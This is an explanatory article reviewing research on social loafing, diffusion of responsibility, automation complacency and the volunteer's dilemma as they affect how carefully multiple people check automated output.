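# Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility when several people check automated output

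## What are social loafing and diffusion of responsibility, and why do they matter for checking machines?

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when one's work is pooled with other people's than when one works alone or is scored separately. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act because others could act too. Social psychologists developed both ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly using tasks that did not involve machines. The ideas matter for checking machines because many safety-critical workplaces rely on human redundancy, the practice of giving the same check to more than one person as a safeguard. How much an extra person helps depends partly on whether each person checks as carefully as they would alone.

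Two people sit at neighbouring computers in a Berlin laboratory, with a movable wall between them. Each runs a simulated chemical plant. In one corner of the screen, an automatic controller works through a series of reaction chambers, displaying a diagnosis for each ("temperature high") and the action it is about to take. The operators believe that the controller is very reliable but not perfect, so they have to cross-check it by comparing its output with the underlying data before accepting it. A full cross-check takes two clicks, one for each of two readings. If an operator does nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappears. The operators share the controller, but each also works alone on sums for an order of chemicals and on the valves of a cooling system. They are scored only as a team, and an error that one of them catches counts for both.

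*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment on how having a partner changes what an operator does. Half of the 36 participants believed they had a partner for the controller, and the rest worked alone. Those with a partner fully cross-checked about 85 of 144 trials on average, compared with about 112 for those working alone. The experimenters faked the teamwork, for example by making each person wait for the partner to type in a network address. The partner could therefore neither help nor get in the way, so the gap came from what people believed about their situation.

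### From rope-pulling to pseudogroups

The imaginary-partner method comes from a much older puzzle about why a group pulls less than the sum of its members' solo pulls. In the 1880s a French agricultural engineer named Ringelmann measured how hard men could push or pull a load, and compared individuals with groups as a side interest. According to the figures later psychologists had, one man pulled 63 kg, three together 160 kg and eight together 248 kg, which is less than four times the solo pull. For decades psychologists knew this work only from a short German summary of 1927, and some thought Ringelmann was a German psychologist who had never published it. Kravitz and Martin (1986) corrected the account in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, using his original 1913 article. They also report that he blamed the shortfall mainly on poor coordination, though he knew that motivation might play a part.

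Poor coordination explains the old figures well. The psychologist Ivan Steiner pointed out that every pair of pullers is a link where timing or direction can go wrong. Two men have one link, three have three, and eight have 28. In units of one man's full strength, Ringelmann's pairs lost 0.14, his trios 0.45 and his groups of eight 4.08, which is roughly 0.15 per link in each case. On those numbers alone, there was no need to suppose that anyone had tried less hard.

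Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, tested whether people pull less hard in a group even when coordination plays no part. They first repeated the rope-pulling with 17 groups of six students, on a wooden frame with footrests and an electronic gauge. Then they tested 36 students one at a time, each with five accomplices who only pretended to pull. Everyone wore a blindfold, on the pretext that the experiment was about visual feedback. The real subject always stood at the front, while the accomplices behind him made noises of exertion and swayed the rope an inch or two. Nobody became suspicious. Because only the subject was pulling, poor coordination could not weaken his pull, so any drop was a drop in effort. Groups like this, in which a person wrongly believes that others are working alongside, were later called pseudogroups.

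Between turns, the idle members stood and watched, so a student who thought he was pulling alone also thought he had the largest audience. Perhaps the audience had made solo pullers try harder, and company had not made the others slacken at all. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) addressed this problem with a shouting task. Six students at a time sat in a soundproofed room in blindfolds and headphones, shouting as loudly as they could while a recording of six people shouting drowned out everything else. By switching one headset to a separate track, the experimenters could make one student believe he was shouting with one or five others when he was shouting alone. The paper also gave social loafing its name.

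The numbers below show output per person in both experiments, as a percentage of what people produced alone.

| Task | People, real or imagined | Real groups | Pseudogroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope-pulling (Ingham and colleagues) | 2 | 91 | 90 |
| | 3 | 82 | 85 |
| | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| Shouting (Latane and colleagues) | 2 | 66 | 82 |
| | 6 | 36 | 74 |

When two or three people pull on a rope, nearly all of the loss remains after coordination problems are removed. With six people, about 14 of the 22 lost points remain, although the two rope studies differed enough in procedure to make the exact split unreliable. Shouting loses more to coordination, partly because sound waves from several mouths cancel one another. Latane and colleagues attribute about half of the total loss in shouting to loafing, which is right for pairs but slightly too high for groups of six (26 of 64 points). Either way,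 people put in less effort when others are working with them, and most of the drop comes with the first one or two companions. This matters here because most double checks involve exactly two people.

Latane and colleagues suggested three possible reasons why people slacken in groups. People may expect others to slack and adjust to match. They may aim to make enough noise rather than as much as possible, and "enough" is easier to reach with help. Or they may see that no one can distinguish their contribution from the rest, so they get no individual credit for hard work or blame for idleness. If a group of *n* people splits the reward for its total output equally, each member receives only 1/*n* of the reward from their own extra effort.

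People are probably more tempted to think their effort is unnecessary when checking a machine than when pulling a rope. Each person's pull adds to the total force, but two complete and correct checks of the same reading are worth no more than one, so a person who trusts their partner to look has some reason to think their own check is dispensable. Karau and Williams, whose 1993 meta-analysis combined the loafing experiments, hold that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help achieve something they value. Their account implies that redundant checking creates nearly ideal conditions for loafing.

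### Feeling obliged to act

The idea of diffusion of responsibility entered psychology through research on emergencies. Darley and Latane (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, used it to explain why witnesses to an attack or a seizure may fail to help when other witnesses are present. The duty to help falls on all of them and no one in particular, and so does the blame if nobody helps. A witness who cannot see what the others are doing may also assume that one of them has already gone for help, which would make a second helper unnecessary or even a nuisance. The wall between the two Berlin workstations creates the same uncertainty, because neither operator can tell whether the other has looked.

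Loafing concerns how hard a person works on a pooled task, while diffusion concerns whether the person feels responsible for acting at all. An operator who cross-checks only seven of twelve chambers because a partner is covering the same twelve is loafing. An operator who notices an odd temperature but doesn't report it, assuming the partner will, may have been watching with full attention but doesn't feel responsible for making the report. The two can occur together, and Latane and colleagues explained both as the result of outside pressure being divided among the people it falls on.

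Self-reports are a poor guide to whether social loafing or diffusion of responsibility is at work. Cymek and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a four-point scale, that they had been solely responsible for the monitoring. The median answer was 4 among those working alone and 1.5 among those with a partner, as one would expect from their instructions. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or how liable they said they had felt. Those with a partner apparently did not feel, or did not admit, that they were trying less, even though they checked a quarter less.

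### What a reliable machine does to a lone checker

A person working alone may also stop checking a machine properly. Automation researchers call this complacency, which means that people monitor an automated system less closely than they should and catch its failures less often than they would when doing the job by hand. Each check takes time, and on a reliable system almost every check finds nothing. The operator gradually learns from experience that skipping a check does no harm, and this is hard to unlearn because it is nearly always true.

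Automation bias is a related problem, in which people rely on an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not point it out. One of the brief's examples is the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, who was watching a film when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had also ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a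 false fire message, even though every other instrument was normal.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes an experiment that compared people's performance on identical events with and without an automated aid. The omission errors came from having the aid rather than from general inattention. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it did not err, but worsened it on the events it missed, which are the ones a human checker is there to catch.

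The lone operators in Berlin left about 22% of trials without a full cross-check. That may not all be complacency, because two other tasks competed for their time. Their checking rose slightly over the 48 minutes, perhaps because the routine got easier, even though the controller never failed. Among people who thought they had a partner, checking fell slightly, and they left about 41% of trials without a full check overall. Complacency, social loafing and diffusion of responsibility all lead to the same observable result, which is that nobody opens a reading. But both groups had the same controller and workload, so the extra unopened readings in the second group came from believing they had a partner, in addition to any effect of the automation.

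### Ways of arranging and scoring a check

The Berlin operators checked in parallel, which means both looked at the same thing at the same time. In sequential checking, people look one after another, as when one inspector passes a finished tray to the next. A sequential check is nonblinded if the second checker sees what the first one found, and blinded if not. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a nonblinded experiment in which people searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. The pictures had red marks on them, and the participants believed that a robot had already inspected the boards and marked the faults.

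Researchers score a checker, such as a circuit board inspector, in terms of hits and false alarms. Marking a cracked capacitor is a hit, and marking a sound one because of a speck of dust is a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well a checker tells problems from non-problems, so an inspector with high sensitivity marks most of the cracks and little of the dust. The criterion is how much evidence the checker wants before reporting a problem. An inspector who marks every dark spot has a very low criterion and will get many hits and many false alarms without looking any more carefully than a colleague. When two people share a job, each may raise their criterion by leaving the doubtful cases to the other. Both will then get fewer hits, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

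### Effort, individual detection and team detection

Individual effort is what one person puts into checking, such as the readings they open or the seconds they spend on a board. Individual detection is the share of real problems that person finds. Team detection is the share that at least one of the checkers finds. The experiments show why inferring one of these from another leads to mistakes.

Cymek and colleagues could measure only effort, not detection, because the controller in their 2016 experiment never failed. People who thought they had a partner did about a quarter fewer full cross-checks. Counting a trial as covered if either member checked it, pairs covered 125 trials, while people working alone covered 112. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second operator. But with only 36 participants, a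 real gain of that size could easily fail to reach significance, so the result is weak evidence that the second person added nothing. It does show that a pair can cover as many trials as one person working alone even when each member checks much less.

Later work from the same line of research let the automation fail. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected no feedback on their own performance cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Here the drop in effort did lower individual detection, and two people together scored no better than one. An earlier experiment of the same design, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), also found that people who believed they had a crewmate cross-checked less and missed more failures.

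People can also miss more defects without any drop in their measured effort. Those who inspected circuit boards after the robot had checked them used the mouse to uncover nearly the whole surface of each board and took their time, as did people working alone. But they found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot had missed, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The researchers suspect that the inspectors who followed the robot paid less attention to what they uncovered, a kind of loafing that a log of clicks and search times would not show.

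## How strong is social loafing, and what makes it stronger or weaker?

The standard estimate of social loafing comes from the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams's 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies. They included studies that compared how hard individuals worked when their work went into a common product with how hard they worked when it was counted separately, whether they were alone or beside others doing the same thing. They wanted to measure effort, so they could not use group totals like Ringelmann's, which mix the effects of low effort and bad timing.

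For each comparison, *d* is people's average effort when working separately minus their average effort on pooled work, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. This puts shouting, pumping air and listing ideas on one scale. A positive *d* means loafing, and a negative one means that people worked harder in the group. The mean *d* was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.48, and 79% of the comparisons were positive. If effort follows a bell curve with the same spread in both arrangements, a *d* of 0.44 means that the average person working separately tries harder than about 67% of people doing pooled work, compared with 50% if there were no loafing.

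The estimate is less certain than that narrow interval suggests. When Karau and Williams removed the outliers, the mean fell to 0.24, which is well outside the interval and corresponds to about 59%. The interval accounts for sampling error around one average, but results varied between experiments far more than sampling error would produce. Some conditions evidently increase loafing and others reduce it, so the average poorly predicts how much any particular pair of checkers will loaf.

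### The steps between effort and reward

Karau and Williams explained the variation with what they called the Collective Effort Model. It extends an older theory of individual motivation, on which a lone worker has to believe only that effort improves performance and that performance brings a worthwhile outcome. On a shared task, the group's performance and the group's outcome come in between. One of the Berlin operators, deciding whether to cross-check the controller while a partner covers the same trials, depends on all of these links:

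- From effort to own performance: opening both readings has to improve the operator's chance of catching a wrong diagnosis. The controller is nearly always right, so most checks catch nothing, and this link is weak even for someone working alone.
- From own performance to group performance: the operator's catches have to add to what the pair catches. They do so only where the partner would have missed the error.
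- From group performance to group outcome: catching more errors has to bring the team something, such as a better score or a safer plant. If a supervisor ignores the pair's reports, it brings nothing.
- From group outcome to own outcome: some of the team's reward, or of the blame it avoids, has to reach the operator.
- The value of that outcome: the operator has to care about it.

A single weak link reduces motivation, however strong the others are. A good partner can weaken the link between an operator's own performance and the group's. If the partner fully checks a share *q* of the trials, regardless of which ones the operator checks, the operator's check makes a difference only on the remaining 1 − *q*. Lone operators in Berlin fully checked about 78% of trials, so an operator who expects the same diligence from a partner can expect their own check to matter on 22%. If the two also split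 a bonus equally, checking earns the operator about 11% of what it would earn a lone worker who kept the whole bonus.

The operators who believed they had a partner cut their checking by about a quarter, far less than 89%. People don't make this calculation while they work, and the model also allows for rewards other than money. Karau and Williams included satisfaction with one's own work and a sense of belonging to the group among the outcomes people value. An operator who takes pride in checking properly gets that satisfaction whether or not the partner has checked.

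Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, built a similar account from the same older theory but put more emphasis on the burden of contributing. He argued that people hold back if they see no benefit in contributing, if they think the group doesn't need their contribution, or if contributing is too burdensome. The burden may be physical, or it may be the resentment of doing more than one's share. For the Berlin operators, a full cross-check took two clicks and some time away from the sums and the cooling valves. Showing both readings on one screen would reduce that burden, but having a partner would still make the check seem unnecessary.

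### Evaluation, redundancy and the value of the task

Karau and Williams sorted the comparisons by the conditions under which people worked. These are some of the averages they found.

| Condition | Mean *d* |
|---|---|
| Others can evaluate a person's work only when people work separately | 0.59 |
| Others can evaluate it in both arrangements | 0.08 |
| Each member makes a unique contribution | 0.03 |
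| Members' contributions are fully redundant | 0.44 |
| People expect their partner to do badly | −0.17 |
| People value the task highly | −0.10 |
| People place little value on the task | 0.90 |

Loafing almost disappears when each person's work can be evaluated whether they work in a group or alone. Shepperd concluded from experiments in which people listed uses for an object that being able to judge the work seems to matter more than being able to identify who did it.

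Two people who check the same reading belong in the row for fully redundant contributions. Under the Collective Effort Model, they should loaf more than most, but the average for redundant work is the same as the overall average. Most loafing experiments probably gave all members the same job, which would make the overall average largely an average for redundant work. The figure of 0.03 for unique contributions suggests that giving each checker different readings would reduce loafing, but then no second person would check for the first one's mistakes.

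The value of the task makes the largest difference in the table. But these rows come from different experiments, and those with dull tasks may have differed from the others in other ways too. Experiments that vary a single condition are better evidence, and Shepperd describes several. In one, Brickner and colleagues asked students, individually or in pairs, for their thoughts on a proposed final exam. Some students were told that their own college might soon introduce it, and others that it would be introduced at another college or after they graduated. Among those working in pairs, the students who might have to take the exam produced more thoughts.

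A reward for the whole group can work too, even if nobody can tell who did what. Shepperd and Wright asked people to list uses for an object, either alone or as anonymous members of a group. They told some people that they could skip a tedious memory task and leave early if they or their group listed as many uses as an earlier creativity test suggested they could. Group members listed fewer uses than people working alone when there was no such offer, but just as many when there was. A bonus for the errors a pair catches might restore some effort without any record of who checked what. A group reward would probably help less when two people check the same readings than when people list ideas, because the checkers' work overlaps.

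People also loaf less when they like the work or the people they work with. Shepperd reviews research by Petty and colleagues in which people who enjoy demanding thought put as much effort into a pooled mental task as people working individually, but put less into a pooled physical task than people who don't enjoy demanding thought. At a secretarial school, students whose typing speed counted towards a group score typed more slowly than individuals when the other members were strangers picked at random. When the other members were three friends they had chosen, they tended to type faster than individuals.

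### When one success is enough

Catching a controller's error takes only one alert operator. Psychologists call this a disjunctive task, one where the group does as well as its best member. In *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, Kerr and Bruun (1983) compared disjunctive tasks with conjunctive tasks, where the group does only as well as its worst member, and additive tasks, where members' results are added together. They expected people to try less hard whenever their own effort seemed dispensable, meaning that the group's success did not depend on it.

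Their first experiment put 189 students of high or low ability into groups of two, four or eight. As they had predicted, ability affected effort in opposite ways on disjunctive and conjunctive tasks. A weak member has little reason to try on a disjunctive task, where only the best result counts and someone else will probably do better, while a strong member can relax on a conjunctive task, where only the worst result counts. Group size made no difference to effort, which Kerr and Bruun attributed to a flaw in the procedure. After fixing it, they tested 73 more people and found that members of larger groups tried less hard on both kinds of task. A third experiment, with 108 people, examined how people learn from performance feedback that the group doesn't need them, and its results broadly agreed with the earlier ones.

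In the second experiment, the experimenters could identify each member's performance at every group size, but effort still fell. Kerr and Bruun therefore called the drop a free-rider effect and kept the term "social loafing" for reduced effort caused by anonymity. Both count as loafing under the broader definition, which covers any drop in effort on pooled work, but they call for different remedies. Putting each operator's name on a log gives them a reason to worry about how their work looks, but it doesn't make their check any more necessary if a competent partner is checking the same readings.

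This is also a reason to be cautious about the figure of 0.08 for work that others can always evaluate. If it comes mainly from tasks on which everyone's output is added together, it may understate how much people loaf on a double check. However, the evidence that effort falls with group size on disjunctive tasks began with a failed test and a repair. The effect of ability is more useful for pairs of checkers, because it appeared at the first attempt and concerns who is in the group rather than how many. A trainee paired with an expert may make less effort because the expert seems sure to catch any errors.

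### Partners who can't and partners who won't

People sometimes work harder in a group because they expect a partner to do badly, which psychologists call social compensation. The average of −0.17 in Karau and Williams's table reflects this, though the gain is small. According to the Collective Effort Model, a person whose partner will contribute little makes up the missing work when the group needs it to succeed and the result matters to that person.

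People sometimes respond to a slacking partner by working less themselves instead of compensating. In an experiment by Kerr that Shepperd describes, people pumped air to reach a set target. Those with a capable, hard-working partner pumped less than those working alone, presumably because the partner would reach the target anyway. Those with a capable partner who was visibly slacking also pumped less. Copying does not explain this, because people who worked for themselves beside an equally idle neighbour pumped as hard as ever. Shepperd's explanation is that people dislike being the "sucker" who does the work while someone else shares the benefit.

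The reason for a partner's poor performance probably matters. People may make up for a colleague who can't do the job, but reduce their own effort when a colleague could do it but won't. A checker might therefore look more carefully after seeing a tired novice struggle, but start skipping readings after seeing a veteran skip them.

Compensation is also probably more limited on a double check than on an additive task. A person listing ideas can produce extra ones to replace those that a partner fails to supply. But if an operator's partner checks nothing, *q* is zero, and the operator's own check matters exactly as often as it would if they worked alone. Under the model, that operator has a reason to go back to working as carefully as a lone operator, but not more carefully.

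### Weak points in the 1993 estimate

Karau and Williams found a mean *d* of 0.50 for experiments in journal articles and 0.05 for those in unpublished documents. Researchers and journals may have been keener to publish experiments that found loafing, which would make the overall estimate of 0.44 too high. But the unpublished experiments may have been less careful, or may have tested conditions in which nobody would be expected to loaf, so 0.05 is not a corrected estimate. The gap is still large enough to make it risky to treat 0.44 as the size of the effect, and selective publication could also have distorted the moderator averages.

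Loafing was also stronger in laboratory experiments, which averaged 0.47, than in field studies, which averaged 0.25. Students in a laboratory usually work with strangers on a one-off task whose results affect nobody, whereas inspectors and plant operators have colleagues, careers and some idea of what an undetected fault would do. Only six of the comparisons involved adults who were not students, and these averaged −0.19, meaning that people worked slightly harder in the group. Six comparisons are too few to establish that working adults don't loaf, but the overall estimate is based mainly on students.

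In studies that asked people how hard they had tried, instead of measuring their effort, the average loafing effect was near zero. The Berlin operators' answers likewise showed no significant loss of motivation. This may be partly because people rate their effort near the top of the scale however hard they work. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), an experiment on double inspection, people rated their agreement that they had put in maximum effort at 5.8 to 6.1 out of 7, whether or not they had a partner. Ratings this high leave little room to detect a drop. If checkers tell their employer in a survey that they work as hard in a team as they would alone, their answers are weak evidence that they do.

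### What later research changes

The main successor to the 1993 meta-analysis, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier's *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (2021), found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. It combined 622 effect sizes, each comparing an individual's effort in a team with their effort on individual work. The researchers preregistered the analysis, recording their plans beforehand. They aimed to combine research on effort losses and effort gains, which psychologists had mostly studied separately.

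Torka and colleagues' average doesn't show that the older loafing experiments were wrong, because it includes many situations that researchers designed to make people work harder. They found motivation losses in some kinds of team and gains in others, depending largely on how dispensable a member's contribution was and whether members could compare themselves with one another. According to TU Dortmund (2021), the university where all three worked, people lost motivation when their contribution was dispensable and gained it when the team could not do without them. Having a moderately stronger teammate to compare themselves with also motivated people. When two people repeat the same check, each one's contribution is dispensable, which still suggests a loss.

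People made less effort when nobody could evaluate their individual contributions, but according to TU Dortmund, being able to evaluate them was not enough to make people work harder in a team than alone. This fits the older average of 0.08, which is close to no difference.

Torka and colleagues expected the meaningfulness of the task to affect loafing, but their analysis did not confirm this. In Karau and Williams's table, task value produced the widest gap, from −0.10 to 0.90. The two analyses may have classified tasks differently, and experiments like the one on final examinations are still some evidence that meaningfulness matters. But the newer result weakens the assumption that people will check diligently just because the work is important.

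The later analysis had similar findings to the earlier one on two of the weak points in the 1993 estimate. Losses of effort again seemed larger in the laboratory than in the field, and the researchers suggest that people may overrate the practical importance of these losses. Gains in effort showed no such difference. People also reported accurately when they had worked harder in a team, but not when they had slackened.

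The meta-analysis has a total sample of 320,632, but its evidence may be less broad than that number suggests. Two of its authors, Hüffmeier and Mazei, had already worked on a very large set of sports results. *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, by Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances from individual and relay races. If the total includes those performances, they make up about 94% of it. The 622 effect sizes are a better guide to how many situations the analysis covers.

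The swimming results are still useful because relay swimmers have different reasons to try. *An empirical link between motivation gain and NBA statistics* (2023) sets out the usual explanation. Every swimmer except the last can hope that a teammate will make up for a slow leg. The last swimmer has nobody to rely on, sees that their own time directly affects the team's result, and swims harder. All of them swim for the same team and have individual times, so anonymity can't explain the difference in effort.

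Surveys of employees also support this, but less strongly. In the second study of *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* (2018), employees reported larger gains in effort during work events in which they felt indispensable to the team. Competition with teammates did not significantly predict such gains. The researchers concluded that indispensability matters more than competition, but a model that gave the two equal weight fitted the data about as well, so the evidence for that ranking is weak. Employees also rated their own effort and indispensability, and working hard may make someone feel indispensable.

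Other recent experiments have found substantial losses. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016) measured effort by recording each worker's actions and weighting each one by the average time that type of action took. On this measure, people in the largest groups put in roughly 30% less effort than people working independently. Some of that difference may not be loafing, because the measure gives no extra credit to a team member who spends longer reading colleagues' work before acting.

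Communication may matter a lot. *Effort And Performance* describes an economics experiment in which people worked on tasks of varying difficulty. Group members who shared the outcome but could not communicate put in significantly less effort than individuals. Groups whose members could interact outperformed both the silent groups and the individuals, and did as well as their best member would have done alone. Their better performance may not reflect greater effort, since talking also lets a group adopt its best member's answer. Still, the Berlin operators were in the same position as the silent groups, because they shared a score and had a wall between them.

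The later findings suggest that 0.44 is a high estimate for trained adults at work, but they give no reason to expect no loafing when two people repeat the same check and nobody scores them individually. No one appears to have settled the matter by repeating the classic experiments to modern standards. In *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a chapter of an open-science textbook, Schimmel and Daniel name Ingham and colleagues' 1974 rope-pulling study as the replication of Ringelmann and cite no preregistered repeat of the rope-pulling or shouting experiments.

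## Does each checker assume that someone else has checked?

Sometimes they do, but this is only one of three reasons for skipping a check that a colleague could make. Suppose an operator shares a controller with a partner and leaves a reading unopened. She may believe that her partner has already looked at it, or that he will look at it later. Or she may not know what he is doing, but feel that he will share any blame for a missed error.

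She leaves the reading unopened in every case, but what would get her to open it depends on her reason. If she thinks her partner has looked, she will open it when she learns that he hasn't. If she is counting on him to look later, she will open it when she hears that he has gone home. If she only feels less to blame, neither piece of news might change what she does. So a remedy that addresses one reason may not address another. For example, a record of completed checks corrects a false belief about what a partner has done, but it doesn't make a shared duty feel like one's own.

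### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latane designed their 1968 experiment with all three reasons in mind. The New York Times had reported that at least 38 people witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese from their apartments and did nothing to help. According to Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy*, later researchers found that the press had reported the crime inaccurately but did not think this undermined the experiments it inspired.

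Seventy-two students at New York University each sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to talk with other students about the problems of college life. The experimenter said he would not listen in, which removed the person most obviously in charge. The other voices were all recordings. One of them mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came round again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could not tell how anyone else was responding. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and stopped after six minutes.

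| Other bystanders the student believed in | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time (seconds) | Chance of at least one report in a real group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latane's formula to their figures. If each of *n* bystanders reports with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. With five bystanders who are each 31% likely to act, that comes to 84%. Each person became far less likely to act, but the victim's chance of getting help before the voice cut out hardly changed.

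The delay mattered. Darley and Latane calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of having been helped, while a victim with five had none. A group that eventually catches an error is good enough for some kinds of checking, such as proofreading a report due next week, but not for the Berlin operators, whose chambers disappeared after five seconds. The seizure figures are rough, since some come from only 13 students.

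These figures fit any of the three reasons for holding back. Afterwards the students ticked which of 15 listed thoughts had crossed their minds. They ticked very few, and their answers did not differ significantly between the conditions. The most common thoughts were uncertainty about what was happening and a suspicion that the seizure was fake. Students who believed there were other bystanders said they had been aware of them, but that this had made no difference. The reporting times contradict that second claim.

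The students' behavior is more informative. When the experimenter ended the session, those who had not reported the seizure often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was being taken care of. Had they been confident that help had already arrived, they would have had less reason to ask. Darley and Latane had the impression that these students had never decided to stay put. They were still torn between the shame of doing nothing and the embarrassment of overreacting, and the presence of others had lessened the shame. That is closer to feeling less to blame than to a definite belief about what someone else had done.

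In one variation, the other bystander said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. If people hold back because they expect a better-qualified person to deal with the problem, his presence should have slowed them down. All five women in this condition reported the seizure before the voice cut out. But five people is a small sample, and as Darley and Latane pointed out, fetching the experimenter took no medical skill.

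### When the danger is plain

Later research confirmed the effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation, which is similar to the average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, and absent in some of them.

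An earlier laboratory experiment led by Fischer, reported by the British Psychological Society, shows how much danger can matter. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and strong, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two people sitting together acted independently at these rates, the chance that at least one would help would be about 12% with the small man, compared with 50% for one person alone, and 64% with the large man. People who sit side by side probably influence each other, so these pair estimates are only illustrative, but they show that company can reduce the chance of any help when the danger seems slight.

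In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were present. Each individual may still have been less likely to step in than they would have been alone. The footage can't settle this because it doesn't show what the same people would have done with no other bystanders there.

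Fischer and colleagues' explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. Most errors in a machine's output are harder to recognise. A wrong diagnosis on the Berlin screen looked just like a right one until someone opened the readings, and an invented legal citation looks like a real one until someone searches for it. The experiments with little visible danger are therefore probably the better guide to shared checking, even where an undetected error could kill someone.

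### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also leave a check to others after weighing the downsides. *Let George Do It* gives the example of a hazard that goes unreported because everyone who sees it believes someone else will report it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled this problem as a game and linked it to Darley and Latane's work.

Suppose that *N* people could check a machine's output and that one check is enough. Whoever checks spends time and effort *c*, and each person in the group, including those who did nothing, gets a benefit *b*. If nobody checks, everyone gets zero. Because *b* is larger than *c*, a person working alone always checks and gets *b* − *c*.

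With two or more people, the best choice depends on what the others do. If someone else is going to check, it is better not to. If nobody else is, it is better to check. When the people involved are alike and can't talk to one another, the natural solution is for each to check with some probability *p*. A person who checks gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who doesn't check gets *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 people does, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). If checking paid better than this, everyone would check, and then each would do better by stopping. If it paid worse, nobody would check, and then each would do better by starting. So the two must pay the same:

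*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)]

Cancelling *b* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*. Each person therefore checks with probability

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

and the chance that nobody checks is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

If a check costs a fifth of what it is worth, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| People | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
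|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises towards *c*/*b*, or 20%. Each person gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as if they did the check themselves, so the extra people gain nothing from the work they avoid.

The game covers only one of the three reasons for not checking, the belief that someone else will probably do it. It leaves out guilt and blame. It also assumes that everyone decides at the same time without communicating, that everyone has the same payoffs and knows this, that each person cares only about their own, and that a single check never fails.

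The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that checks never fail. If a check instead catches an error 90% of the time, and two people's misses are independent, a lone checker misses 10% of errors. By the same reasoning as before, with *c*/*b* still at 0.2, two people each check about 86% of the time and together miss about 5% of errors, so the second person helps. At this ratio, a second person makes things worse only if a check catches more than about 96% of errors. The table therefore applies better to looking up whether a court case exists, where one search nearly always gives the answer, than to finding a faint crack in a circuit board.

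In the game, making the machine more reliable lets more errors through. The value of a check depends on how often the machine errs, so if errors become half as common, *b* halves and *c*/*b* doubles to 0.4. The chance that neither of two people checks then rises from 4% to 16%. Half as many errors occur, but each is four times as likely to go unchecked, so twice as many get through. A lone person in the game would still check everything, unlike the complacent operators of real machines.

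People's choices depart from the game's predictions when their costs differ. Suppose checking has a cost of 0.1*b* for a quick checker and 0.4*b* for a slow one. In the game, each person checks with the probability that makes the *other* person indifferent between checking and not checking, so the quick one checks 60% of the time and the slow one 90%. The experiments in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) contradicted this odd prediction. Theories in which people settle on an obvious volunteer fitted the results better, but they could not explain the diffusion of responsibility that also appeared.

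The dilemma goes away if the group can agree beforehand which one of them will check, because nobody then gains by departing from the arrangement. The dilemma persists when several people receive the same request and none of them is assigned to it, as when a programmer asks a whole team to review some code.

### Checking claims in company

In the volunteer's dilemma, people hold back because a colleague's check would make their own unnecessary. Jun, Meng and Johar (2017) found in *Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking* that people check less even when others are merely present. In eight experiments, participants judged ambiguous statements and could choose to have them verified. An article from the researchers' university, Columbia, reprinted by Ivy Exec, describes the materials as headlines on simulated news sites and Facebook feeds. Participants who sensed that others were present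 flagged roughly 35% fewer statements for checking than those who felt they were alone.

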